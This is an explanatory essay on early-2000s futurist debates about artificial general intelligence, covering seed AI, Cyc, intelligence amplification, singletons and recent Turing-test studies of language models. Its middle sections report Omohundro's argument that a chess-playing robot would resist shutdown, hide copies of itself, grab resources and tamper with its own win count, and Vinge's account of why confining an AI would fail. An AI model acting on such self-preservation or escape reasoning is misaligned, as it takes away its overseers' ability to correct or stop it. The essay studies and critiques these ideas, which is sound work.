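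The argument from chimpanzees is weaker than Yudkowsky sometimes made it sound. In 2008 he called it only a light suggestion, because five million years was long enough for "a good deal of complex adaptation". By 2011 he was arguing that the same period was too short for major changes to the brain's architecture. The anatomy also fits a view he rejected. If people have the same brain areas as chimpanzees, only larger, greater size may explain much of the difference in intelligence, and culture may explain much of the rest.

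### Ten insights and a desktop computer

Like Larry Page, Yudkowsky was struck by how small the genome is. He thought that at least 90% of it was junk and that the brain was less complicated than the Windows Vista operating system. Page concluded that AI mainly needed computing power, but Yudkowsky took the small genome to mean that the missing ideas were few enough for people to find.

At the Jane Street debate in 2011, he guessed that about ten more insights were missing, each as large as the account of causality in Judea Pearl's book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*: "Definitely not one. Not a thousand. Probably not a hundred either." He based this on how much an encyclopedia of cognitive science could already explain, and acknowledged that it was one of his more intuitive claims. The number shows how he pictured the problem, but it is almost impossible to check directly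 because nobody can list insights that nobody has had.

Yudkowsky's estimate of the necessary hardware was just as rough. Moravec had predicted in 1988 that the supercomputers of 2008 would match the power of the human brain. Yudkowsky suspected that a mind about as capable as a person's could run on an ordinary desktop computer of 2008, or perhaps even of 1996. He thought that evolution had designed the brain poorly and that its slow neurons must make it very inefficient. If a neuron can fire 200 times a second, a one-second thought has to finish in about 200 consecutive steps, however many neurons work in parallel, while a 2 GHz processor can take two billion steps in that time. But he described his figure as "a very rough eyeball estimate, no real numbers behind it".

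Under both guesses, researchers would first understand intelligence. Yudkowsky had little patience with plans to skip this step, which he compared to hitting the problem with "a really big rock". One such plan was to buy a supercomputer as powerful as the brain and run the most advanced neural networks on it, which is close to what AI companies later did. He accepted that copying a brain in detail would eventually work, and that simulating evolution would too, though the simulation might take a computer the size of the Moon.

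He also objected on safety grounds that people who do not know how their AI works cannot predict what it will do. This objection holds up well, even though he was wrong to dismiss neural networks, because engineers can now build very capable systems without fully understanding or controlling them.

### The plan for a seed AI

Yudkowsky thought that an AI might start with all the right parts in primitive form, as a "complete but imbecilic mind", and then help to improve itself. He did not expect programmers to write a finished superhuman mind. He thought an AI could start this way because human designers can plan ahead, whereas evolution has no foresight and so produced complicated animals with narrow abilities long before general intelligence. In 2006 the Singularity Institute's website was asking for money to build this kind of AI, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*.

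Suppose the programmers give this AI an ordinary programming problem, which is to find a better way to store and retrieve memories. If the AI uses the old method itself, it can install the new one in its own code and start the next problem with a better memory. People have invented writing and science, which help them think, but they have never been able to rewrite how their own brains work.

Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest receives $30 over three years, and the total *y* grows in a straight line with time *t*:

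*y* = *mt*

where *m* is the yearly payment. An owner who uses the interest to buy more bonds earns interest on those as well, so the growth depends on how much there already is:

d*y*/d*t* = *my*

Here *m* is the rate of interest, and the solution is exponential growth, *y* = *y*₀e^(*mt*), from a starting amount *y*₀. He did not think an equation this simple could describe a real self-improving AI. He argued that past progress, made while human brains stayed much the same, was a poor guide to what would happen once the system doing the research was also the one being improved.

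Self-improvement could also fail. Whether a nuclear chain reaction grows or dies out depends on how many further neutrons each neutron releases. With an average of 1.0006, the number of neutrons grows about 400-fold over 10,000 rounds, while with 0.9994 it shrinks to about a 400th. Similarly, a compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, might rewrite itself once to run 50% faster and then be unable to improve further. Yudkowsky expected programmers to improve a seed AI until each improvement led to enough others, after which it would improve rapidly. He thought steady progress between these extremes was unlikely because it would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns.

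Hanson was not persuaded by the mathematics. In a real economy, dozens of things speed one another up, and growth is usually still exponential. A model that includes only two of them and leaves out diminishing returns can produce growth that shoots up to infinity. The feedback in a seed AI would have to be much stronger than everything holding it back, and Hanson thought Yudkowsky had not shown that it would be.

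### Goertzel's visit to Google

Goertzel shared Yudkowsky's belief that AGI was mainly a problem of understanding the mind. His company, Novamente, was designing a system of cooperating modules. It planned to have its systems learn first from sights and social encounters in virtual worlds such as Second Life and later from Wikipedia and other texts, whereas Mahoney would have started with the text.

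*Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?* (Goertzel, 2007) describes Goertzel's visit to Google at the end of May 2007 to give a talk. Some of his colleagues suspected that the company had a secret AGI project, and Norvig introduced him with a joke about the rumours. Page had asked whether Google should be doing something about "Strong AI". Norvig said he had responded by entering human-level intelligence in the company's planning software for 2030, and that within an hour someone had added a Macintosh version, due 90 days later.

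Goertzel came away thinking Google was making no serious attempt at AGI, and he doubted it would succeed if it tried. The company had excellent programmers and enormous amounts of data, but he considered AGI "a deep conceptual problem" that neither would solve. A fellow researcher who had interviewed there thought Google had plenty of money and engineers but too few thinkers, and would produce only a "cute toolbox" of clever algorithms and raw data. One reader of the post pointed to Google's translation program, which had used *cerradura*, the Spanish word for a door lock, for a canal lock that a boat was passing through. The reader thought a company working on AGI would have a translator that used context.

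Goertzel predicted that if Google ever got an AGI, it would "buy it rather than build it". Google bought DeepMind in 2014, but three years later researchers at Google designed the transformer, the type of neural network behind most of today's language models. Goertzel was probably right about Google's intentions in 2007, when Norvig was so cautious, but he was wrong to think that a company devoted to code and data could not produce the important ideas.

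### Lenat's lesson from Eurisko

In the 1980s Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that used heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could apply them to its own heuristics. It improved some of them, used the improved versions to make a few more changes, and then stopped making progress. Lenat concluded that it had stalled because it knew too little. Yudkowsky thought in 2008 that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built, and that it had stalled because it lacked the abstract understanding that lets people skip most of the possibilities in a search.

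Lenat thought that earlier researchers had kept starting from scratch when they should have been building one large, shared collection of knowledge. Hanson explains in his book with Yudkowsky that the plan for Lenat's project, Cyc, was for people to enter knowledge by hand until the program had enough to ask good questions, read, and learn for itself. It needed that knowledge first because a reader who does not know that people have hearts, or that doctors examine them, will learn little from a story about a stethoscope.

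Cyc can also prove things that nobody has entered. It can work out that Bob has a heart from "Bob works as an engineer" and the rules "every engineer is a person" and "every person has a heart". Its makers now count about 40,000 predicates, the properties and relations used in such statements. In 1993 Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha described the software as mere scaffolding for this content, and said they changed it only when it could not handle something they wanted to enter. They wrote that other researchers could go only so far by adjusting empty programs, and that sooner or later someone had to "bite the Content bullet".

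Hanson defended Cyc in 2008. People had criticised its logical language, choice of facts and secrecy, but he thought any project of that size would attract such complaints. He argued that if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat believed, serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge, because nobody else had a collection of comparable size and scope. But he did not expect human-level AI soon, since Cyc still held only a small fraction of common sense.

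### Renaming every symbol

Yudkowsky thought that Cyc contained almost no knowledge at all. He proposed a test: replace every English name in a program with a random one, and see what the program can still do. Applied to Bob, it works like this:

| Original statement | After renaming | Another reading that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Bob is an engineer | G17 is a G42 | The *Titanic* is a liner |
| Every engineer is a person | Every G42 is a G08 | Every liner is a ship |
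| Every person has a heart | Every G08 has a G93 | Every ship has a hull |
| So Bob has a heart | So G17 has a G93 | So the *Titanic* has a hull |

The program reaches the same conclusion after the change, but nothing in these statements makes it a conclusion about hearts. People had been supplying that meaning when they read the English words. Deep Blue passes the test easily, because its knowledge of bishops lies in how it moves and values them, and it would play just as well if they were called G51. Yudkowsky allowed that Cyc might understand the number four, since it might be able to count, but he considered the rest fake. He had made a similar point in 2002, citing the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who compared relying on such a network of symbols to trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary.

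Hanson replied that the test was unfair to any system designed for conversation. If someone replaced every word you spoke or heard with a random one, you could not converse either, but that would not show you had known nothing. Yudkowsky then pointed out that nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France, although a chimpanzee's mind is far more sophisticated than Cyc. Hanson answered that computers already did many things chimpanzees could not, and that answering encyclopedia questions might be a useful ability to develop first.

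The test shows that a few linked symbols carry very little information about the world, but it is less clear that this is true of a very large number. Each new statement rules out some alternative readings. For example, G17 can no longer stand for the *Titanic* once the program also contains the statements that G17 eats breakfast and has a sister. Language models show how much can be learned from arbitrary symbols, because they receive each word or piece of a word as an arbitrary number. A model would learn just as well if the whole vocabulary were renumbered before training, because it learns how to use each word from the words that appear around it. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc's entries held much less knowledge than their English names suggested, but its arbitrary symbols were not the only problem.

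### Hanson's case for content

Hanson believed that almost every kind of ability comes from a large amount of content, and his case for this did not depend on Cyc. His favourite comparison was New York. Its layout dates largely from the days of horses and typewriters, and nobody fully understands why it works so well. But if a brilliant planner laid out a better city in the desert, few New Yorkers would move there, because New York's value lies in its people and the thousands of particular things they do. He thought a mind likewise depends mostly on the many things it knows and the routines it has learned.

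After the 2011 debate, Robin Hanson listed his reasons for thinking that powerful insights into architecture are rare. Research on innovation finds that most of its value comes from many small improvements, and that the few big ones usually depend on many small ones. Older AI researchers had told him that new architectures were nearly always rearrangements of old ones. Most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods more intensively, and recent ones owed a lot to combining many small contributions. He also cited Douglas Lenat's experience with the program Eurisko. Finally, he thought that even the transitions to farming and then to industry had come from better ways of spreading innovations.

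Hanson used Douglas Engelbart as an example of how little a few great insights can do alone. Engelbart understood in the early 1960s that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team should have been able to use its tools to build better ones and so pull far ahead of everyone else, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought that such tools also needed thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of users and builders.

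Hanson also quantified what Yudkowsky's view required. If researchers found 20 deep insights in a row, each of which made an AI twice as effective, the AI would become 2²⁰, or about a million, times as effective. Hanson thought that even this would be "nowhere near enough" for a project that started out knowing almost nothing to overtake the rest of the world.

Yudkowsky replied that intelligence is less like a city than a car, which has a definite design and does a particular job. Hanson thought "intelligence" was closer to a word like "betterness", a name for a vast range of abilities. This was probably their deepest disagreement, and neither comparison can settle it. Hanson could use many past innovations as evidence, whereas Yudkowsky relied heavily on the single case of human evolution. But ordinary innovations are a weaker guide if machine intelligence is as unusual as Yudkowsky believed.

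### What each view predicted

| View | What its holders should have expected | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | A few deep insights lead to AI that needs only modest hardware | Old methods become generally capable when they run on far bigger computers |
| Goertzel | AGI comes from people who study how minds work | A company focused on code and data builds it |
| Lenat | A program with enough hand-entered facts begins to read and learn for itself | Programs learn to read without such facts |
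| Hanson | Many people add small improvements, and AI projects share large stores of knowledge | One new architecture makes accumulated knowledge unimportant |

Another of Hanson's predictions is harder to judge. In 2008 he called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence. When Yudkowsky asked whether babies don't grow up on raw data, Hanson answered that they are born with a great deal of information about which patterns to look for, and that parents then direct their attention and tell them things. He added that an AI would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage". Web text is raw data in the sense that nobody has prepared it for a machine, but it also contains much of that heritage. A system that learned from it could therefore disprove Hanson's claim about raw data while supporting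 his claim that an AI must inherit human content.

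## The views on augmentation, autonomy and who would own AI

The futurists also disagreed about whether AI would be a tool that made people cleverer or a system that pursued goals by itself. Another question was whether everyone would have their own AI or a few organisations would run it for everybody else. Even people who thought general AI was a long way off cared about these questions, because intelligence amplification could come first.

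### Engelbart's writing machine

Douglas Engelbart had made the case for amplification in the early 1960s, when few people had used a computer directly. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) said he wanted to make people better at approaching, understanding and solving complex problems.

Engelbart thought that technology and culture had already augmented people a great deal. His *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) listed four sources of help: physical tools, language, methods of working, and training. He wanted to improve all four together, because a change in one alters how useful the others are.

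Engelbart illustrated this with an imaginary typewriter that had a pen-like reader. The typist would sweep the reader over lines in an old draft, and the machine would retype them. This would save some typing, but he expected the larger benefits to come later. If rearranging a draft took almost no effort, writers could put down thoughts in any order and sort them out afterwards. They could then follow more complicated trains of thought and adopt working methods that had been too much trouble before. A small improvement in a basic skill could therefore change how someone did much harder work.

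### Vinge's case for amplifying people

Vernor Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence could lead to superhuman intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that amplification was probably a much easier route than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. AI researchers would have to work out what people are and then build all of that into a machine, whereas amplification could start with a person.

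He also thought that amplification was already happening, mostly without its developers noticing. He counted any improvement in how people find and share information. He guessed that someone with a PhD and a good computer could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because those tests were meant for people working without a computer.

Vinge suggested letting teams of a person and a computer enter chess tournaments, which might encourage research on amplification just as admitting computers had encouraged research on AI. He also suggested that programs that help people make decisions could take guidance from their users as well as give them answers. He was interested in connecting computers directly to the brain, too. He thought that even 100 bits per second would be very useful to stroke patients who otherwise had to choose from menus.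 A connection through the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place an enormous number of electrodes with great precision.

Amplification appealed to Vinge partly because he saw no way to stop AI or confine it safely. He argued that advances in automation gave such a competitive advantage that a country that banned such advances would let someone else get them first. To show why confinement would fail, he asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by captors who thought a million times more slowly than their prisoner. A year the prisoner spent planning an escape would feel like about half a minute to the captors.

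Vernor Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer than building AI. By the end of his 1993 essay, he would say only that it might give people more options.

Vinge (2005) was more specific about how augmentation could help. He was hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it very hard to be optimistic about a hard one, which he compared to an avalanche. Thousands of researchers were already working on amplification, including many who never thought about the singularity. He thought amplification might let them keep up as events accelerated, and the internet might let very large numbers of thoughtful people follow what was happening and give advice. He admitted that this might not slow the transition at all, though it could give people some control over it. This fairly modest claim assumes that amplified people would be able to follow what the machines were doing.

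### Fang and talon

Vinge also reported an objection from his friend Mike Gannis, who thought that amplifying people might be more dangerous than building machines. He argued that evolution has left people with "millions of years of bloody baggage", whereas a machine designed from scratch might be much less destructive. Gannis joked that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first. A reviewer of the 1993 essay had similarly worried that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite".

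Vinge thought that Gannis had a point and suggested two ways to reduce the danger. He argued that nobody could ban secret military research, so governments should do much more to encourage public research. As many people as possible should also benefit from it, because humanity as a whole was already wiser than any one person. These proposals address the worry about an elite better than the worry about human nature. Giving a million people the same powers makes it harder for one of them to dominate the rest, but it doesn't make any of them less aggressive.

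The objection also assumes that a machine would not inherit its makers' faults. But language models are not really minds designed from scratch, because they learn from human writing, which contains plenty of rivalry and deceit.

### Software between authors and readers

Peter Norvig had a less ambitious idea of how people and computers would work together, which he called "AI in the middle". The software only has to connect intelligent authors with intelligent readers. For example, a search engine can send an article about heart disease to a doctor who understands it, even if the search engine does not.

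Jon Udell, who spoke at the Acceleration Studies Foundation's 2005 conference, wrote that a few vocal members of the audience were unhappy to hear this because they wanted a talk about true machine intelligence. They were just as unhappy with another speaker, Scott Rafer, who said strong AI might not arrive in their lifetimes. Rafer expected many of its benefits to come anyway, as people got better at labelling and filtering information for one another.

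Udell was more sympathetic. He thought that while people waited for the singularity, they should make better use of ordinary human intelligence and computer networks. He also met Engelbart at the conference and described Engelbart's vision as worldwide collaboration against threats to human survival.

Norvig's phrase described Google well in 2005, but it depended on people continuing to do the writing. Software that composes its own answers takes over part of the author's job, even if it learned to write from human authors.

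### Why Yudkowsky expected AI to outrun amplified people

Eliezer Yudkowsky did not think that tools like Engelbart's mouse could keep up with a self-improving AI. In *Engelbart*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that such tools help with only the visible part of thinking. Writing, he said, depends mostly on unconscious work, and a mouse cannot improve the brain processes that find good ideas and sentences.

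If an inventor expects a new writing tool to make people 20% more productive, but overestimates tenfold how much of their effort goes into struggling with the typewriter, the real improvement is only 2%. Robin Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that modern computer tools had made office workers only 10% more productive than in 1950. Yudkowsky replied that the size of one improvement mattered less than whether it led to others, as in his example of a compiler that rewrites itself. He expected the gains from such tools to peter out quickly.

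A small group with excellent tools would also depend on everyone else. If it created only 1% of the technology it used, making its own staff 50% more productive would speed up its overall progress by just 0.5%. The group could not easily give other people Engelbart's talent either. Yudkowsky mentioned the shutdown menu in Windows Vista, which 43 people at Microsoft helped design over more than a year, with unimpressive results. He thought that no software yet written could turn an average user into an Engelbart, and that doing so would probably require rewiring the brain.

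A seed AI could redesign the hidden parts of its own thinking. If it could also do more and more of the work once done by outsiders, its improvements would no longer depend on thousands of human engineers.

This is a strong argument against expecting too much from word processors, but a weaker one against expecting much from an assistant that suggests ideas and drafts whole arguments, since that assistant helps with the work Yudkowsky thought tools could not help with. But the more of this work the assistant does, the less clear it is that it is amplifying the person.

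Yudkowsky saw some value in enhancing human intelligence. In 2008 he said he would pursue it, among other things, if he came to believe a hard takeoff was impossible. tsvibt (2025) reports in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that Yudkowsky suggests it as a main way to avoid extinction from AI, assuming people first delay AGI for a while. These positions are consistent, since people who expect AI to advance faster than human enhancement will want to slow AI down before relying on enhanced humans.

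### Omohundro's chess robot

In a March 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), Steve Omohundro tried to work out how a self-improving AI would behave, whatever its original purpose. He used the example of a robot whose only goal was to play chess. He argued that unless its designers were very careful, it would resist being turned off, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources.

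He assumed that an AI has a goal, can predict the results of its actions, and chooses the actions most likely to achieve the goal. He did not think it mattered whether the AI was a neural network, a theorem prover or something else. Once it was powerful enough, it would have good reason to improve its own software, because a better algorithm would help with every future task. If the programmers blocked access to its code, it would treat the barrier as another problem to solve. Even if they made it dislike changing itself, it might build a second program to do the forbidden work.

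Self-improvement would carry a risk for the AI too. A careless change could turn a system that loves books into one that burns them. Omohundro concluded that the AI would want to understand itself thoroughly and state its goals clearly before making changes.

Most goals conflict with others, so the AI would also need a way to weigh them. Economists use a utility function, which gives each possible outcome *o* a number *U*(*o*) for how desirable it is. A rational agent then chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

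*EU*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*)

Here *P*(*o* | *a*) is the probability that the agent gives to outcome *o* if it takes action *a*.

Many AI systems do not start out this consistent. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, argued that self-improvement would make them consistent, because inconsistency wastes resources. Suppose someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. In every city they have a reason to move on to another, and if each trip costs $100, they spend $300 to return to where they started.

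Inconsistent beliefs can be just as expensive. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain. It would pay $6 for a ticket worth $10 if it rains, and another $6 for a ticket worth $10 if it doesn't. It would then have spent $12 to collect $10, whatever the weather. A theorem that began with the mathematician John von Neumann's work in the 1940s shows that an agent with no weaknesses of this kind must act as if it were maximising expected utility.

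Evolution also tends to remove harmful mistakes, but only in situations that animals actually meet. Omohundro recalled a bird that mistook its reflection in his family's car bumper for a rival and attacked it every day for a month. Evolution had not removed this mistake because the bird's ancestors had not encountered shiny bumpers. Omohundro thought that a self-improving AI would look for its weaknesses before anyone exploited them.

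He then identified four "drives" that would help with almost any goal:

| Drive | What it might mean for a chess robot |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Rewriting its software to get more chess out of the same hardware |
| Self-preservation | Preventing anyone from switching it off |
| Acquisition | Obtaining more computers and energy, eventually even from space |
| Creativity | Inventing new ways to win |

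The formula leads to self-preservation even if no one programs in a fear of death. Suppose the robot's utility is the number of games it will win in the future. It expects to win 1,000 if it stays on and none if someone switches it off. It could try to hide a copy of itself, which would take up the time it needs to win 10 games and would have a 50% chance of success. The expected utility of hiding a copy is 0.5 × 990 = 495, while that of doing nothing is 0, so the robot tries to hide a copy.

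By the same reasoning, the robot has a motive to protect its utility function, because a future version that no longer cared about chess would win fewer games. Omohundro allowed a few exceptions. For instance, an AI might add a desire for revenge to its goals and reveal this to a rival, since a believable threat can prevent an attack.

Much also depends on how people write the goal. If they tell the robot to maximise the number stored in its record of wins, it can change the number and never play again. Omohundro thought this problem would disappear if the goal referred to what people wanted to happen in the world.

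### How far the argument goes

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, defined the drives as tendencies that would be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so he did not claim they were inevitable. He suggested giving AI systems goals with built-in limits on the resources they could use, though he expected the systems to remain under some pressure to acquire more. He thought choosing the right utility function was now the critical problem, and that people outside technology should help choose it.

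The step from the theorem to real machines is the weakest part of the argument. *AI prediction case study 5* notes that the theorem shows what an inconsistent agent can lose, but not that an AI will be driven to become consistent. An AI might never meet anyone who could exploit its mistakes, or fixing them might use more resources than the mistakes waste. The theorem also doesn't restrict what an agent values, so a driver who enjoys circling between Memphis, New York and Chicago isn't wasting money. The dangerous behaviour appears when an AI cares about distant results in the world, such as the total number of games it will ever win, and cares too little about anything that would restrain it.

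Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that a chess program that searches only among chess positions has goals with no meaning outside the game. More computing power would help it find better moves but would never lead it to hide from its owner. This is a good reason not to worry about ordinary chess programs, but it does not rule out Omohundro's robot, which he assumed could reason about the world and its own code. An agent that can edit files and run programs is already closer to that robot.

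Others wanted more technical detail. An anonymous commenter on a blog post about MIRI's 2007 Singularity Summit said that a later talk by Omohundro had not impressed computer scientists at Stanford, because he could not explain how he would solve the problems that had defeated earlier attempts at self-improving AI. That is a reason to doubt that he could build such a system, but it is not evidence about how one would behave. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares found Omohundro's arguments "intuitively compelling" but mainly philosophical, and set out to state them more formally.

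### Talking computers and digital twins

Many people at the 2005 conference pictured a friendlier AI that would know its user well and help with everyday life. Ron Kaplan, from Stanford and the research centre PARC, and Marti Hearst, from Berkeley and Yahoo, debated talking computers against this background.

The Acceleration Studies Foundation imagined people asking machines which friends they had not talked to recently, or asking their bathroom what to take for a cough. It expected these systems to learn people's preferences and history, and hoped they would help educate children and help speakers of different languages communicate. The foundation foresaw one serious problem, which was who would be liable when people trusted the advice of "our early, primitive machines" too much.

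It was less clear who would run these systems. The foundation expected developers to draw on people's own archives of emails and conversations, and on computing power spread across many machines. But Hearst pointed out in the debate that a search engine could use other people's queries to correct your spelling, because someone else had probably made the same mistake and fixed it. A company with everyone's queries can do this much better than a computer with only yours, so even a very personal service may work best when one company runs it for many people.

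John Smart, the foundation's president, went further and imagined a software double for each person. He says in *Your Digital Twin* that he began writing about the idea in 2003. The twin would build a rough statistical model of its owner's values and intentions, and the owner would train it by talking to it. It would then advise them on what to read, watch and buy, and how to vote. Smart expected these twins to make mass campaigns and direct votes on new laws much more common, and thought governments might respond with rules to prevent "mobocracy", or mob rule.

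Douglas Lenat also expected people to want personal AI assistants. According to Hertling in *The SINGULARITY*, Lenat listed this demand at a later panel as one of the forces pushing towards the singularity, along with demand for better question answering and smarter computer games. Among the opposing forces, he listed the possibility that large companies might find other ways to stay dominant.

People can want a personal assistant without wanting to own it. A human accountant can know a client's finances in detail while working for a large firm. Smart expected digital twins to appear on the leading software platforms, so a company might well own the machine that modelled a user's values. He considered how twins would change politics, but a company that controlled millions of them could also influence politics.

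### Computing as a public utility

The business and technology writer Nicholas Carr made the best-known case for central computing in his 2008 book *The Big Switch*, which compared computing to electricity. Nineteenth-century factories produced their own power, first with waterwheels and steam engines and later with private generators. In the early twentieth century they began to buy electricity from central power stations, which could produce it more cheaply. Carr expected companies to give up their own computer rooms in much the same way once networks were fast enough for them to use distant data centres.

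Sharing servers saves money because customers are busy at different times. Suppose one company needs 100 servers during the day and 20 at night, while another needs 20 during the day and 100 at night. Separately, they would need 200 servers, but a shared data centre could serve both with 120. The same applies to AI systems that need expensive chips, because most people would leave their own chips idle for much of the day.

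Computing differs from electricity in ways that weaken the comparison. An electricity company can supply its customers without reading their letters, whereas a company that runs your assistant may have to process them. Computing had also moved away from central machines before, when personal computers took over much of their work. Carr's economic argument explains why central computing would be cheaper, and most people do now use AI through companies' data centres, but people also care about things other than cost.

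Carr warned that this future could concentrate wealth, because an internet company could serve millions of people with very few employees.

### Bostrom's singleton

Nick Bostrom considered a much more extreme kind of centralisation in his 2006 paper *What Is a Singleton?* A singleton is a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level. Yudkowsky's examples included a superintelligent AI with advanced technology that nobody else had, a federal world government with its own military, and a shared computer system that people could control only with an 80% majority vote.

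Whether there is a singleton is a separate question from how centralised computing is. If five rival companies ran all the world's AI, computing would be highly centralised but there would be no singleton. Conversely, a world government could be a singleton even if everyone had their own AI at home.

Yudkowsky thought a good future might require a singleton, or at least rules that held everywhere. Without either, powerful groups would waste enormous resources on defense and race to use up the resources of space before their rivals did, and nobody could be sure of preventing slavery or torture in some remote place. But he thought the wrong singleton would be disastrous. If an AI with no concern for people could gain 10 units of utility by trading with them and 1,000 by taking over, he expected it to take over.

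Hanson agreed that people might want a singleton if they could choose what kind it was, but he worried about how anyone would create one. A group that believes its rivals want total victory may stop cooperating with them and put everything into winning, and the belief comes true if the rivals then do the same.

Hanson thought that an AI project that announced a plan to take over the world was effectively declaring total war. Yudkowsky objected that he was writing a computer program, cooperated with the world whenever he went to the supermarket, and had not stabbed anyone. Hanson replied that a person stepping on an ant might not call it war, but could be in serious trouble if the ant turned out to be much stronger than expected. Even if no AI could easily take over the world, a project could still provoke a dangerous conflict by saying it planned to build one that would.

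## The sceptics' case and what language models did to it

Many people thought machines would not match human intelligence for a very long time, if ever. Their arguments often mixed two claims that need different evidence. The first, about performance, is that a machine that lacks something, such as a body, will never talk or write well. The second, about understanding, is that a machine doesn't know what it is talking about, however well it talks. Anyone can test the first claim by reading what the machine writes. A moving letter of condolence would be evidence against that claim, but it wouldn't show that the program knows what grief is.

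### A bet about bodies and feelings

In 2002 Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. They put $20,000 on it, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) could imagine a computer getting a perfect score on the SAT or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because he thought both depended on remembering facts. But a judge in a Turing test can ask about anything, including art, childhood and falling in love, and how they relate to one another. Kapor argued that people answer such questions from lives spent in a body, among other people, with feelings that shape what they can think. A computer has none of this, so he expected a smart judge to expose it by asking about the most human subjects.

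Kurzweil thought machines could get the knowledge they needed from scanned books. Kapor replied that people learn mainly from experience and that book learning is "a layer on top of that". Most of what people learn is tacit, meaning they cannot fully put it into words, so a machine that absorbed a whole library might still have obvious gaps.

The argument had a weakness even in 2002. The bet allows only typed messages, so a person, like a machine, cannot show the judge knowledge that is impossible to put into words. Tacit knowledge might still affect what people type, for instance by making an account of a bicycle crash more convincing. But those effects would then appear in the text, and a system trained on enough accounts of crashes can learn to reproduce them. Mahoney's compression argument also depends on the fact that predicting text well takes knowledge the text never states.

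### Passing for human

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego reported the best-known test of whether language models can pass for people. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time on a split screen, and had five minutes to work out which was the person. According to Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, 126 students and 158 people from an online survey platform took part, and another 205 people later did a 15-minute version.

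Jones and Bergen gave the models one of two sets of instructions. In the basic version, they explained only that this was a Turing test. In the persona version, they also described a character to play, an introverted young person who knew a lot about internet culture and slang. Judges who could not tell the model from the person at all would pick the model as the human half the time.

| System | Instructions | Length | How often judges took it for the person |
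|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Basic | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | None | 15 minutes | 17% |

Most judges made small talk about daily life, opinions and feelings, roughly where Kapor expected a machine to fail. GPT-4.5 with the persona convinced them more often than the real people did. Judges tended to trust whoever made small typing mistakes or admitted not knowing something. But some judges were not as smart as Kapor had in mind, since ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, fooled nearly a quarter of them in the five-minute test.

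The models also needed help from the researchers. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models could appear human but might not be as good at working out how to do so.

A Finnish test in 2026 removed most of this help. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the experiment that the human players received and had it write its own instructions. They expected it to fail, because models have much less Finnish than English to learn from and everyday Finnish differs a great deal from formal Finnish. Of the 36 judges, 17 identified the person correctly, 16 chose the model, and 3 were too unsure to count either way. Segersven and Henttonen scored this as

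(correct − incorrect) / all judges = (17 − 16) / 36 ≈ 0.03

where 1 means that every judge was right and 0 is what guessing would produce. With so few judges, the true score could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.36, so people may still be somewhat better than chance at this. The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions each.

Segersven and Henttonen also sorted the judges' 178 round-by-round verdicts by the kind of evidence used. Judges who relied on language did worse than chance, with a score of −0.35, largely because they took slang as a sign of a person. Those who relied on memories, feelings and tastes scored 0.14, a little better than chance. Evidence about the body and the senses made no difference, although judges relied on it in only 14 verdicts. An earlier test among rock climbers gave Kapor's argument more support. The model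 in that test could use the slang and get the facts right, but it could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

Imitating a particular person is harder than inventing one. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system from ten years of one author's messages and asked the author's friends and colleagues to tell the system from the author. They chose the real author in 13 of 20 rounds. In another 10 rounds, judges compared the system with friends who were also pretending to be the author, and preferred the system in 7. Chance could easily have produced either result. Wellyanto and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which imitations built from private messages did far better with strangers than with people who knew the person.

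Machines were easier to spot by voice. People correctly recognised about 84% of spoken conversations between a person and a machine, according to *Human or Machine?* (2026).

None of these results settles the bet, which has much stricter rules. In *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, a total of 24 hours. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must at least equal those of two of the people. Even if all four candidates were people, two of them would fail this ranking test unless there were ties.

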